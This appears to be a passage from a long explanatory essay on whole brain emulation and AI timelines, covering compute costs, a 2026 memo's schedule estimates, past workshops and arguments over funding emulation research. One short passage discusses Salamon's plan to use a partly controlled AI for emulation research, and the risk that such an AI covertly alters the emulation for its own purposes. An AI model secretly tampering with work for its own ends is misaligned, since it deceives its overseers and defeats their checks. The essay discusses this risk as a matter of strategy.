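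In 2023 Byrnes hoped for maps of whole primate brains in the 2020s and whole human brains in the 2030s, if all went well. The primate date now looks much too optimistic, since even a complete mouse map is probably years away. The near-tie is also only with *brain-derived* AI, since stored connectomes would not slow down language models and other de novo AI, which are already far ahead.

### Which is likely to come last now?

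In Sandberg's 2014 model, computing power came last in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. When he used a different record of computing prices, neuroscience came last in 51% and computing in 32%. When he assumed slow, steady exponential improvement in computers, computing was usually last again, and the median date for emulation moved to 2115. Which obstacle seemed most important therefore depended largely on the hardware forecast.

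Researchers now worry more about the shortage of data than about computers, which makes it more likely that the brain model will come last.

The answer still depends heavily on how detailed an emulation must be, as calculations with today's AI chips show. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second and has typically cost about $30,000. At that speed and price, Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of the computing needed to emulate a human brain imply the following costs for the chips alone. The last column assumes that costs halve every two years from 2026 to 2048, which is close to Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation.

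| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Cost now | Cost in 2048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing of each neuron and the state of its synapses | 10¹⁸ | $30 million | $15,000 |
| Also electrical activity within each neuron | 10²² | $300 billion | $150 million |
| Also concentrations of chemicals | 10²⁵ | $300 trillion | $150 billion |

Real costs would be higher because a brain model also needs a lot of memory and communication between chips. Still, a rich company could already afford the computers for the simplest of these models. If such a model is good enough, an overhang is already growing. If a faithful emulation has to track electrical activity within each neuron, computing might become affordable at about the same time as scanning and brain models are ready, in which case there would be few emulations at first. If it has to track chemical concentrations, computing could easily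 come last.

A long delay would make an overhang more likely at every level. Another 20 years of halving would cut the cost of the middle model from $150 million to about $150,000. Chip makers may not keep up that pace for 40 years, but demand from AI companies gives them a strong reason to try. Those companies would probably be using most of the computers, so emulations would have to compete with AI for them.

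Current trends therefore favour an overhang, at least for the simpler models, but don't especially favour a surprise. Researchers plan to emulate a fly and then a mouse before they attempt a human, and a convincing mouse emulation would show everyone that the modelling problem was nearly solved. Somebody would then have to build the microscopes to scan a human brain, unless one had already been scanned.

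## If AI comes first, could it build brain emulations, and would they still matter?

General AI will probably exist long before anyone can emulate a human brain, and it could then do much of the remaining research on emulation. In 2011 Salamon suggested using a limited, partly controlled AI for this research, so that emulated people could then build more powerful systems. If AI development were halted, emulation would still come after AI, but more slowly, with human researchers using narrow AI tools and no general AI.

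### Narrow tools under a halt

Some supporters of emulation have considered where such tools would help. Allison Duettmann and Anders Sandberg chaired a meeting in Oxford in May 2023, which Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) records. There David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, presented "a concrete plan that might work to get human uploads before 2040", given unlimited funding. In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, Dalrymple, Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI discussed which parts of the work AI could speed up. One of them ranked the parts from easiest to hardest:

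- tracing neurons in images, which deep learning had begun to speed up by 2017
- modelling how a nervous system behaves, given its wiring
- directing a microscope's beams to where they will reveal most, so that imaging takes less time or equipment
- designing the microscopes and the machines that prepare and slice tissue
- planning the manufacture of the microscopes, and dealing with breakdowns and repairs

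The last would require something close to a superintelligence that could maintain a fleet of robots without human help, and a halt would presumably forbid such a system.

It would also be hard to rely on AI tools alone to find out why a brain model fails. If a laboratory scans tissue, simulates it and gets the wrong activity, the fault may be in the simulator, the scan or the original recording, or the model may be missing a process that nobody measured. AI assistants could check the first three in parallel. But recognising a missing process requires a deep understanding of biology, and one participant feared that researchers would keep adjusting a bad model's settings until it fitted the data.

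Another suggestion was to practise on organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory. Researchers could record all of a living organoid's activity, then slice and scan it and see whether a model built from the scan behaved the same way. This would allow many quick tests without killing an animal. However, an organoid doesn't do anything, so nobody could check whether its copy had kept a memory or a skill.

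A halt to AI development could also hinder emulation. Limits on training large models might apply to a program that predicts how neurons behave. A finished emulation would probably need thousands of AI chips, and its owners could use the same chips to train a forbidden AI, so inspectors would have to watch emulation projects closely.

However, a halt now would leave researchers with much more than narrow tools, because AI agents can already do some research tasks on their own. Emulation researchers would have far better assistants than the workshop's participants had in 2023, but they would still need to build the microscopes and spend years collecting data.

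### How long would general AI need?

The most detailed estimate is in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo that djbinder posted on LessWrong on 28 April 2026. The memo assumes that superintelligent AI makes tracing and proofreading almost free, designs the experiments and greatly improves the simulation software. Three stages would still be slow because they involve living cells or preserved tissue, and each depends on the results of the one before.

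| Stage | Time | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the rules by which neurons change | 3–12 months | Each batch of cultured neurons takes one to three months to mature |
| Scanning and emulating at least one mouse | 2–4 months | Researchers must compare the copy's behaviour with a mouse's, and repeat the work if something is wrong |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | Laboratories must prepare, stain and image about 1.2 million blocks of tissue |

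The shortest times add up to seven months, though djbinder gives roughly six months as a very optimistic total and thinks it could easily take more than a year. The memo's summary suggests several years. The fastest schedule would require about $10 billion of equipment and almost no mistakes.

Even a year may be too short. By the memo's figures, finishing the human scan in three months would require about 64,000 microscopes, and manufacturers now make only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. djbinder expects factories to build them while the earlier experiments are under way, which would be very hard to organise even with AI in charge.

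Testing could cause another delay. To find out whether an emulated person stays sane for a year, researchers have to run the emulation for a year of its own time. At five times human speed, which djbinder considers about the maximum, this takes ten weeks. If the person does not stay sane, the researchers have to correct the model and restart the test.

AI might avoid some of the physical work by simulating neurons instead of measuring them. Measuring how a cultured neuron changes costs about $30 to $100, whereas simulating the molecules in one small part of a neuron would cost $20,000 to $2 million with current methods. But a simulation shows every step of the change, while the laboratory measurement destroys the cell and shows only the result. A very capable AI could make simulations much cheaper, but it could not make neurons mature much faster.

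Scanning might be harder to avoid. Methods that leave the brain intact are far too coarse or reach only a millimetre deep. X-rays can image small pieces of preserved tissue without slicing them, but djbinder calculates that scanning a human brain this way would take millions of years at the speeds achieved so far. In the workshop participants' discussion, someone cited Logan Collins's estimate of about one year. The estimates presumably differ because the first is based on what existing equipment has done and the second on what a much better facility might do. X-rays are also poor at telling molecules apart, so a fast X-ray scan might lack the chemical information that emulators need.

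Another difficulty with Salamon's plan is that the AI doing the research would be only partly under control. People would have to check that it had not altered the emulation for its own purposes, and they may not understand brains well enough to do so. The plan works best if people can trust the AI to copy a person but not to do the job they want the copy to do.

### What would an emulation cost to run?

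The memo's cost estimate starts with 170 trillion synapses. A simple program would update each of them 10,000 times a second, using about eight arithmetic operations each time:

1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 10⁴ × 8 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

The neurons add only about 2%. An Nvidia H100 can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations per second on this kind of problem. That is a fifteenth of the speed used for the cost estimates in the previous section, because a brain model can't use the parts of the chip designed for multiplying large tables of numbers. The arithmetic alone would need about 209,000 chips. Moving data in and out of memory so often would raise the number to between 400,000 and a million.

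Most of this work is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average, so nothing has happened at more than 99.9% of the updates. A better program would update a synapse only when a signal arrived, calculating how it had changed since the last one. djbinder expects this to cut the total computation by a factor of 10 to 50. Using less precise numbers would halve it again, roughly offsetting the extra computation needed to add long-term plasticity. The total would then be about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, which about 5,000 chips could handle.

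However, the chips also have to store the state of every synapse, including the inactive ones. This takes about 3.5 million gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory:

3,500,000 ÷ 80 ≈ 44,000 chips.

Memory is now the main limit. djbinder rounds the result to 40,000 chips and treats this as the pessimistic case. Deleting the weakest synapses might reduce the number to about 20,000, the memo's central estimate, or to 10,000 if most of them can be removed. At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, and the full range is $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

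These figures are uncertain. Nobody has tested such deletions on a detailed brain model, and removing half of a person's synapses might also remove part of what makes them who they are. The AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices containing the calculations, and djbinder describes them as rough.

A senior office worker costs about $200 an hour. An emulation running at between one and five times human speed would cost $8,000 to $40,000 for each hour of work it produced, or 40 to 200 times as much. Emulations compare even worse with AI, since the 20,000 chips needed to run one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. According to a forecast that djbinder uses, the world will have AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. Those chips could run about 2,000 emulations if they did nothing else.

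Emulations would become cheaper as computers improved. If computing costs halved every two years, an emulated worker would cost no more than a living one after about 11 to 15 years. But the same improvements would make AI cheaper too, so emulations would not catch up with it.

An emulation's owners might also train a smaller program to imitate it. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith estimated that about 10¹⁵ operations per second would probably be enough to match the brain's abilities, hundreds of times less than the memo's estimate for a detailed emulation. djbinder thinks such a program might imitate the next few seconds of someone's behaviour with fairly little computation. It's much less clear whether it could imitate how a person's beliefs would develop over several years, and training it to do so might require running the original emulation for all that time.

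### Five times human speed or a thousand?

Salamon's example assumes that emulations run at 1,000 times human speed, so a four-year lead becomes 4,000 years of research. But djbinder puts the limit at about five times human speed, because of the need to keep thousands of chips synchronized.

The model advances in steps of 100 microseconds of brain time. In the memo's design, every chip has to finish a step before any can begin the next. At N times human speed, the chips have 100/N microseconds for each step. With 20,000 chips, each simulates about 4.3 million neurons, which takes about 11 microseconds of arithmetic per step.

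| Speed relative to a human | Microseconds per step | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Plenty of time |
| 5 | 20 | About 9 microseconds left for synapses and communication |
| 10 | 10 | Too little time for the arithmetic |
| 100 | 1 | About as long as one message takes to cross the network and return |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | Light travels only 30 metres |

The limit of five times human speed depends on the number of chips. Ten times as many chips could do the arithmetic in about 1.1 microseconds. If communication added only one microsecond, the emulation could run at nearly 50 times human speed. It would cost $400,000 an hour, but each hour of emulated work would cost about $8,000, much the same as at five times human speed. Real networks would probably be slower, but signals between distant neurons in the brain take several milliseconds to arrive, so a well-designed program might not need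 to send all of them at every step.

A thousandfold speed-up would require either a much simpler brain model or special hardware that keeps memory and processors very close together. Both are possible, and an advanced AI could help with them. A hardware overhang of today's chips would make it easy to run more emulations, but not necessarily faster ones. Earlier writers who imagined very fast emulations mostly expected them to run on much better computers, whereas djbinder asks what could run soon after general AI.

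This speed matters a great deal for the argument that emulation would give researchers more time. At five times human speed, a four-year lead provides 20 years of research. In the earlier example, where safe AI took 200 more years of work than unsafe AI, the careful group would need a lead of 40 years instead of ten weeks. More copies could make up for some of the lost speed, but only on work that they could divide among themselves.

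### What would people use emulations for?

Since AI would do most work more cheaply, emulations would matter only if they had an advantage that AI lacked. The usual proposal is to copy people who are already trusted. Supporters of Dalrymple's plan want to run emulated AI safety researchers faster instead of slowing AI down. The introduction to their discussion compares this with an OpenAI plan to build an automated safety researcher, but suggests that a copied human might be more reliably on our side than a language model.

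djbinder replies that the copies would arrive too late, cost too much and run only slightly faster than the originals. A faulty copy might be in the mental state of someone who was drunk or insane. djbinder shares Bostrom's doubt that even a perfect copy would stay trustworthy, and adds that developers will have put far more effort into testing and inspecting AI.

Cost would matter less for a few very important jobs. Running one emulation all year would cost about $350 million, which a large AI company could afford if it badly needed a particular person's judgement. But the company could also hire the living person, which would be much cheaper and wouldn't require a fatal scan. An emulation's owners could also read every value in its memory, which weakens the argument that AI is easier to inspect, although researchers already have years of practice at inspecting language models.

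A more ambitious proposal is to gradually make an emulated person with good values superintelligent, so that nobody has to specify human motives from scratch. djbinder's main objection is that everyone else would have to stop improving other AI, which would be more capable and easier to upgrade. A large increase in intelligence would also change a brain far more than do the drugs that already alter people's personalities. Bostrom's scheme of testing each enhancement on a few volunteers might catch some of the damage, but it would also slow the process.

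Researchers could instead keep a few emulations as a reference for human values and study them to work out what other AI should aim for. This use depends much less on cheap computing. It would also allow experiments that are impossible with living people, such as asking someone the same moral question a hundred times from the same starting state, changing one detail each time.

djbinder thinks language models already contain a rich picture of human values because their developers train them on so much human writing. Researchers can also interview living people without killing anyone. A few emulated people might not represent humanity, and scanning more of them would add to the cost. The hardest thing to copy accurately would be how a person's values might develop over years of reflection, which is probably what researchers would most want to know. The proposal might therefore be useful eventually,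 but probably not in time to guide the development of the first very powerful AI.

Some emulation researchers have become less confident about the safety case. Schons writes in Asimov Press that reducing the risks from AI was originally the main reason for studying emulation, but Schons is now less sure that emulation would help, because AI is developing so fast. The essay puts more emphasis on science, including the chance to try some mental health experiments on a computer first. A comment on *Digital people could make AI safer* accepts that there is only a small chance of getting emulated people before AI.

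The memo has received little criticism. It drew only two comments on LessWrong, djbinder's own and one that largely agreed with it. The lack of criticism is weak evidence that the argument is right, since few people seem to have read the memo closely.

### Why a halt would change the answer

Unless AI development stopped, AI would keep improving while laboratories built the first emulation. By the time the emulated person could do useful work, the most important decisions about AI might already have been made, perhaps by AI itself. djbinder therefore thinks emulations could make a large difference to safety only if governments agreed to stop AI development and maintained the agreement for long enough.

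How long is enough depends on when the halt begins.

| Halt to AI development | Who does the research | Likely wait for a human emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Before general AI | People, with the AI tools they are allowed to use | Decades |
| After general AI | General AI, under human control | One to several years |
| None | General AI | One to several years, while other AI keeps improving |

*Deconfusing Pauses*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, distinguishes a long-term moratorium on AI from measures that only slow it down. A pause of a few years might be long enough to produce brain emulations if general AI already existed and people could safely use it for brain research. If governments stopped AI development before that point, producing emulations would require a long-term moratorium.

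During a long moratorium, emulations would not have to compete with steadily improving AI. Their high cost would matter less, because computers could get cheaper while the research continued, unless the agreement also restricted chips. Even emulations that ran at only five times human speed would be useful if nobody else was rushing to build a superintelligence. Researchers could also spend years checking that the first emulated people were sane before giving them any responsibility.

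A pause after general AI would be shorter but harder to keep. Several companies or countries might already have systems that could improve themselves, and each would have to trust the others not to let them do so. They would also have to let those systems design experiments and run laboratories without letting them do AI research, even though much of the work on simulating neurons would look similar to AI research.

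## Should brain emulation research be sped up, steered or avoided?

Someone who wants brain emulation to come first may have good reason not to fund it, because the same money could also speed up brain-derived AI. Some people accept this risk and want to speed up emulation anyway. Others would support only the brain research that seems least useful to AI developers, or would avoid emulation research altogether.

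### The 2011 workshop

The Singularity Institute held a two-day workshop on AI strategy after the Singularity Summit of 2011, and Anna Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser wrote the report. The workshop was an expert elicitation, in which organisers combine participants' estimates into a group judgement. According to the results quoted in the forum discussion *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, the group estimated "a roughly 14% chance of win" if de novo AI came first, and advised against accelerating technology related to brain emulation.

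These results seem to conflict, because pessimism about AI is usually an argument for emulation. If everything short of a win counts as a catastrophe, de novo AI carries an 86% risk. By the earlier formula for two successive transitions, emulations with a 15% risk of their own would then be worthwhile if they reduced the later risk from AI by only about 3%.

The participants saw considerations on both sides and used timing to decide between them. They thought work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligent machines sooner, and that less time to prepare would make a good outcome less likely. They also expected brain-derived AI to arrive before emulation. Salamon and Muehlhauser admitted the elicitation had many shortcomings and presented the advice only as the group's current best guess.

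The 2011 group's advice against a push is consistent with the 2009 poll that Salamon reported. Someone familiar with the workshops that followed these summits told Gwern Branwen that everyone there wished uploads could come first but couldn't see how to get them without getting dangerous brain-derived AI on the way.

Wei Dai asked whether the argument about timing also implied that nobody should accelerate de novo AI. He was told that it did, and that the institute had already recommended this elsewhere. Dai then asked whether some topics within emulation might still deserve support, as the institute believed some topics within AI did, and was again told yes. He suspected that emulation offered more such topics than de novo AI. He had mostly stopped working on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, because it seemed to help the builders of unsafe AI as much as anyone else.

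Dai also thought 14% was optimistic, and wondered whether the participants had counted partial successes as wins. Their reasoning is hard to check. Someone in the discussion said that researchers at the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute had spent thousands of hours talking about strategy but had published almost none of it.

### The case for speeding up

Supporters of a push see it as differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones in order to change which comes first. This usually means favouring safer kinds of AI. An Effective Altruism Forum post about digital people extends the idea to emulation and makes four arguments:

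- Emulated people would be cheaper to consult than living ones, so AI developers could afford to have a human judgement behind many more of a system's decisions.
- They would be faster and easier to copy than living people, which would reduce the gap in power between humans and AI.
- They could do much of the work for which companies want AI, so there would be less reason to invest in AI.
- A society with emulated criminals and spies would learn to guard its computers, and emulated people would demand protection from being copied or enslaved on a private server. The same precautions would make it harder for a dangerous AI to spread.

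The first two arguments depend on emulations being cheap and fast, which early ones probably wouldn't be. The third is doubtful even if they were. The post concedes that an economy full of emulations would grow much faster, so AI research might receive more money even if its share of the total fell. Companies would also want workers who never needed a break. The argument about computer security is more original and doesn't require emulations to be cleverer than AI, but society would have to suffer the crimes before it learned from them.

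One reader thought that emulation was so unlikely to come before general AI that funding it would mainly advance AI, which "basically invalidates the entire approach". Steven Byrnes strongly agreed. The author accepted that this might be the most important objection, and suggested keeping the research secret or trying not to understand the brain in too much detail. Both would be difficult, as earlier sections explained.

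Another reader opposed emulation because, once digital minds exist, a sadist might easily create huge numbers of them and make them suffer. This reader would support any promising, non-confrontational way to slow the research down. The author answered that the question was when emulation should arrive, not whether it should, and that the threat would lead people to police computers more thoroughly. However, timing affects this danger too, because emulations would be easier to abuse if they arrived before good safeguards.

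In *Hurry Or Delay Ems?* (2011), Robin Hanson lists considerations that can support either hurrying or delaying emulations. Some people regard a world of emulations on subsistence wages as an abomination and want to delay or prevent it. Others see a vast number of lives worth living as a reason to hurry. Delay might give people more time to think about the transition, but they may not think about it seriously until they see somebody working on it. Many of these disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed about the risk from AI.

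### The 2023 workshop in Oxford

By 2023 many researchers expected general AI much sooner than they had in 2011, and some reached the opposite conclusion to the earlier workshop's. They thought that if general AI was coming soon, speeding it up slightly might matter less than having some trustworthy digital minds when it arrived. In May 2023, Foresight Institute gathered about thirty researchers in Oxford to discuss whether emulation could be sped up enough to be ready in time. According to its report, the strategy can work only if general AI is not extremely close, a concerted effort could speed up emulation significantly, and that effort would not create other serious risks or ethical problems.

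The speakers disagreed about the first two conditions. Lisa Thiergart had shortened her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five, or around 2028. Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome discussed uploading a human within five years, and proposed that a scan of every synapse could take a year and cost less than $100 million. Schons's later estimate for the first human wiring map is about a thousand times as high. McIntyre also suggested that transformers, the kind of network behind language models, might learn the "language" of brain structure. That was an interesting idea in 2023, but scanning a brain would still require the microscopes.

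Jacob Cannell, an independent researcher, argued that emulation is economically viable only if the total cost of scanning the brain, processing the images and running the finished mind does not exceed the cost of general AI. Otherwise, most employers will choose AI. A project whose only purpose was safety could still be worthwhile if it cost more, but a patron would have to fund it because customers would not.

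The participants also formed groups and voted on which project proposals deserved a small grant. The winner received $3,000 towards a survey of methods for imaging neurons, synapses and membrane proteins. The second prize of $2,000 went to a plan to upload the simplest possible set of neurons and check that the upload had kept a memory. The third prize of $1,000 went to a group that wanted to map how brain-computer interfaces, which connect a brain directly to a machine, might help with AI safety. These were sensible first steps, but they show how far the field was from the concerted effort that the strategy requires.

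According to the report, part of the problem is how science is organised. Emulation would need a large engineering organisation with shared goals, whereas universities tend to reward short projects that explain something. Many neuroscientists are also sceptical, partly because the Human Brain Project, a billion-dollar European research programme, damaged the field's credibility.

The workshop participants discussed the risk that understanding human cognition would speed up AI, and Thiergart stressed that emulation researchers should keep some technical findings confidential. The grants are in tension with that advice, since a public survey of the best imaging methods would help anyone who wanted to study the brain's algorithms. The survey would probably do little harm by itself, but the workshop produced no rule for deciding which findings to publish.

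The later workshops had a broader aim. The announcement of Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) again proposed changing the order in which technologies arrive, but it included brain-computer interfaces as well as emulation. The interfaces would be available sooner and wouldn't require copying anybody. Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology Workshop*, held in San Francisco, listed "insights into how to build more human-like AGI" among the possible benefits of such research. Critics of emulation would call this the main danger. An AI modelled on the brain's learning system would learn more like a human, but it might have none of a person's kindness.

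### Mapping the brain's drives first

Byrnes thinks this is a reason for researchers to work out the drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem before the cortex's learning algorithm, ideally long before. Those drives include the social instincts that make people care about each other. If researchers work out the learning algorithm first, programmers will be able to build a powerful learner but won't know how to make it feel something like compassion, even if they want to.

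Neuroscience is moving in the order that Byrnes fears. The researchers who are best at algorithms mostly study how a reward signal changes what the brain has learned, and rarely how the brain calculates the reward. They study the drives mainly when they are relevant to a disease. For example, there is plenty of data on the hunger circuits because of obesity, but much less on loneliness.

Byrnes supports connectomics because he expects a wiring map to help much more with the drives than with the cortex. The cortex is fairly uniform, and researchers already have a detailed sample of it, whereas the hypothalamus and brainstem contain a few thousand peculiar groups of neurons. Byrnes estimates that scientists carefully describe about ten more of these groups each year, a rate at which 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A map could show which groups connect to the circuits of interest and deserve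 an experiment first, though it would not explain what the groups do. Human data would be best, since human social drives may differ from those of chimpanzees in important ways.

A funder who accepted this argument would fund maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem, preferably ones that include the chemical signals between cells, but not attempts to find the cortex's learning rules. Byrnes applied this distinction to Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly. In 2023 he doubted that Eon could turn a connectome into a working emulation, but he still encouraged people to support its mapping work. He also played some role in an essay about mapping a mouse brain for AI safety, published by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. He says that a White House document on funding priorities cited the essay.

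This plan has two weaknesses. A laboratory that learns to map the hypothalamus cheaply can map the cortex with the same machines, so a funder can choose the first target but can't control every later use. The plan also matters most if dangerous AI will learn the way a brain does. In 2023 Byrnes expected language models to level off before they could transform the world. They have kept improving since, and nobody knows whether understanding a circuit that produces compassion in people would help in training them.

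### Probes for recording inside the synapse

Eth would steer research with a different tool, nanoscale neural probes. These hypothetical devices would be small enough to record activity inside the parts of a living neuron. Large numbers could work at once, so researchers could watch whole circuits without losing the details of each synapse. No existing instrument can do this in a living brain.

Eth thinks emulation probably needs such probes because neurons process information in their branches and synapses as well as by firing. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped researchers could combine scans of dead brains with experiments on neurons in dishes. Eth strongly doubts that this would supply enough detail, since neurons may behave differently in a living brain. Builders of brain-derived AI need the probes less because they want general principles rather than every detail.

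Probes would therefore help emulation most, brain-derived AI less and de novo AI least. This could make matters worse by causing brain-derived AI to arrive first instead of second. Eth thinks it probably wouldn't, because emulation and brain-derived AI rely on similar research and would tend to arrive close together, while de novo AI could arrive much earlier or later than both.

Suppose, for illustration, that brain-derived AI is due in 30 years and emulation in 33, and that probes bring brain-derived AI forward by five years and emulation forward by ten.

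| De novo AI is due in | First to arrive without probes | First to arrive with probes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | De novo AI | De novo AI |
| 50 years | Brain-derived AI (30 years) | Emulation (23 years) |

In this example the probes never cause brain-derived AI to come first, and they sometimes prevent it. But if they brought emulation forward by only two years more than brain-derived AI, emulation would still lose the close race, and everyone would have less time to prepare. Eth similarly supports faster work on emulation only if it does not raise the chance that brain-derived AI comes first. Eth also warns that it may be bad if the probes lag far behind the rest of neuroscience.

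The first row now looks much more realistic than the second. If de novo AI is only a few years away, probes that nobody has built will not change which technology comes first. Such probes might still be useful during a long halt, or for connecting people's brains to computers.

Eth also gives reasons to speed up the safer technology instead of trying to slow the riskier one. Far fewer people work on safeguards, so one more researcher makes a bigger difference. Companies with money at stake would resist a slowdown, and a campaign for one might lead scientists to dismiss all talk of safety as alarmism. If careful researchers left the field, careless ones would continue without them. These are good reasons for a person choosing a career, but they do not show that a particular project is a safeguard, and opponents of emulation research think it is one of the riskier technologies.

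### The case for avoiding emulation research

The 2026 essay against emulation research argues that a project would give AI developers useful parts of the brain's design long before it produced an emulated person. It recommends avoiding projects that aim at a human emulation, but not all of neuroscience. In the comments, the author opposes only work that noticeably weakens "security through obscurity", meaning the protection we have from misuse of the brain's algorithms because nobody knows how to copy them. Research that could help living people become more intelligent seems excellent to the author, even if it requires somewhat better access to the brain.

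One reader disagreed, arguing that companies will build more powerful AI without any help from brain research unless governments ban it, and that if governments do ban it, emulation is the safest thing to fund. The author replied that emulation research is itself research on general AI. A ban would be hard to maintain if scientists kept discovering algorithms that needed little computing power, which is what a subsidised emulation project would be looking for.

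Byrnes agreed with the essay's main conclusion. If people told him only that they were going to do emulation research, he would guess the work was harmful, though he would want to ask more questions. But he thought mapping whole brains was useful enough to be an exception, and he and the author argued about it at some length.

Byrnes first argued that much of the dangerous information about the cortex is already public, including atlases of the genes active in each kind of mouse cortical cell. He thought a whole-brain map was very unlikely to reveal anything about a cortical column that researchers had not already measured with a small grant. He also thought that people exaggerate what a developer could do with a copied circuit. Even the fastest modern computer, he said, cannot simulate every transistor in the 1972 video game Pong in real time, although it can easily run a program that plays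 the same game. Similarly, a developer would have to understand the cortex's method and rewrite it.

Byrnes also argued that a map might reveal what an animal knows but not how it works out something new. He worries only about the second ability, because language models can already apply existing knowledge. AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics, so they can evidently work out some new things too. This weakens his distinction, but it also means that an algorithm copied from the brain would add less.

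The author was less sure about projects that only map the brain than about complete emulation projects. A mapping project would not produce an emulation by itself, and might or might not help AI developers. A successful emulation project must find the dangerous pieces of research along the way, so by judging only projects that aim at a full emulation, the author could avoid predicting which pieces those would be. Publishing a connectome would still be bad if it made a partial emulation significantly easier. The author conceded that an approach based on wiring maps seemed somewhat safer than training a large model to imitate recordings of brain activity, as another reader had proposed.

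The author also distrusted the kind of bargain Byrnes was offering. AI companies had justified building powerful systems by saying they needed them for safety research, and the results had been bad. Funders had not been able to tell good bargains from bad. The author compared the situation to a used-car lot that probably has a good car somewhere, but where the buyer can't identify it and should shop elsewhere.

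Byrnes called this an overreaction. He thought that speeding up AI should count heavily against research but not automatically rule it out, so people still had to examine each argument. In his own field, he argued, developers need an algorithm that learns to obtain rewards before they can build general AI, but they don't need to know which rewards would make it kind. Somebody will discover the algorithm anyway, whereas the right rewards may remain unknown unless safety researchers look for them. The author replied that such work was probably safe because it avoids the core of how intelligence works, but would probably fail for the same reason. Without understanding that core, researchers can't tell whether a mind would keep its values as it changed itself.

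This stemmed from a disagreement about how soon general AI will arrive. The author thinks it is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, and that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay it much further. On that view, shortening a 30-year pause to 28 years would not be worth an extra 0.1% chance of solving the safety problem, to use the author's rough numbers. Byrnes puts the chance that general AI is more than 20 years away somewhat below half. He doesn't expect any halt to cover basic research everywhere, and points out that research that might make uranium enrichment cheap is still legal. He therefore wants slow projects to start now, so that a basic human connectome might exist in 2040 or 2050.

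If the schedules described earlier are right, general AI will probably arrive before either date. That makes Byrnes's map less likely to be finished in time, and the author's long pause less likely to happen. His exception for connectomics is most convincing for maps of the brain regions that control drives, and for projects that don't go on to build working models of the cortex.

### What would $100 million buy?

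The 2026 memo by djbinder tries to quantify both the benefit and the harm. It assumes that brain emulation can help only if governments halt AI development after general AI exists and then use that AI to finish emulation research. It tries to estimate how much sooner the first emulation would arrive if someone spent another $100 million beforehand.

| Years until general AI | Other spending on emulation before then | Extra $100 million as a share of the total | Months saved by all the spending | Months saved by the extra $100 million |
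|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | $250 million | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 | $600 million | 15% | 2 | 0.3 |
| 20 | $3 billion | 3% | 3 | 0.1 |

djbinder expects the savings to be tiny because general AI would redo most of the earlier work better and faster. The slowest step would be learning how neurons change, and human researchers can't do much about that in advance. A longer wait for general AI would give the field time to produce more lasting work, but it would also make the extra money a smaller share of the total.

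Saving a week or two matters only if the halt collapses during that time. Let T be the number of months that emulation takes, Δ the number of months saved, and h the chance per month that the halt collapses. The probability that the halt lasts for T months and then fails within the next Δ months is approximately

h × Δ × e^(−hT),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. If h is very small, the halt will probably last long enough anyway. If h is large, it will probably fail before any emulation is ready. The expression is largest when h = 1/T, which gives

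Δ / (e × T).

With T at 12 months and Δ at 0.3 months, this is 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%. That is the halt's 37% chance of lasting a year multiplied by its 2.5% chance of then failing in the next nine days. djbinder lowers the figure to 0.3% because the true collapse rate is unlikely to be the one that makes the money most useful.

Two more guesses complete the calculation. The memo gives a 1% chance that the world agrees on a halt and that emulations turn out to be useful in it. In that case, having them before the halt failed would reduce the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. The total benefit is

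0.003 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.000003,

or three in a million. The first few million dollars would do more good per dollar, and djbinder thinks that $10 million might be worth spending but that $1 billion would be much too much.

The result depends heavily on when the halt begins. If it began before general AI was developed, human researchers would have to do the work, and money spent early would save far more time. If, to use invented numbers, emulation then took 30 years and early spending saved two of them, the maximum chance of making a difference would be 24 months ÷ (2.718 × 360 months), or about 2.5%, nearly three times the earlier figure. People who expect an early halt therefore have a better case for funding emulation than the memo implies.

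On the other side, the memo estimates how much the $100 million would speed up AI. It attributes about 3% of progress in AI to neuroscience, after classifying 20 past advances by how much they owed to brain research. Thirteen of them owed it nothing significant. It also reckons that $100 million is about 7% of what the world spends each year on the relevant kinds of neuroscience:

0.03 × 0.07 = 0.0021 of a year, or about 0.8 days.

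The memo's range is 0.2 to 4 days, which djbinder calls negligible, but the benefit is even smaller. If delaying AI by a year would reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.14 percentage points, the harm from losing 0.8 days would outweigh the three-in-a-million benefit. Many people who worry about AI would value an extra year much more highly than that. By the memo's own numbers, the $100 million could therefore be slightly harmful as well as a poor use of money.

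Critics of emulation research would also object to the 3% because it is an average over ordinary neuroscience, and they are worried about a rare discovery by a project that is deliberately trying to make brain tissue work in a computer. If the project had a 1% chance of bringing general AI forward by five years, the expected acceleration would be 18 days, more than 20 times the memo's central estimate. The memo does consider this kind of breakthrough, assuming a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience supplies a missing idea worth five years of progress, which raises the field's share from 3% to 10%. But it assumes that an emulation project is no more likely than other neuroscience to find that idea, which the critics deny.

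### How often would a push have to succeed?

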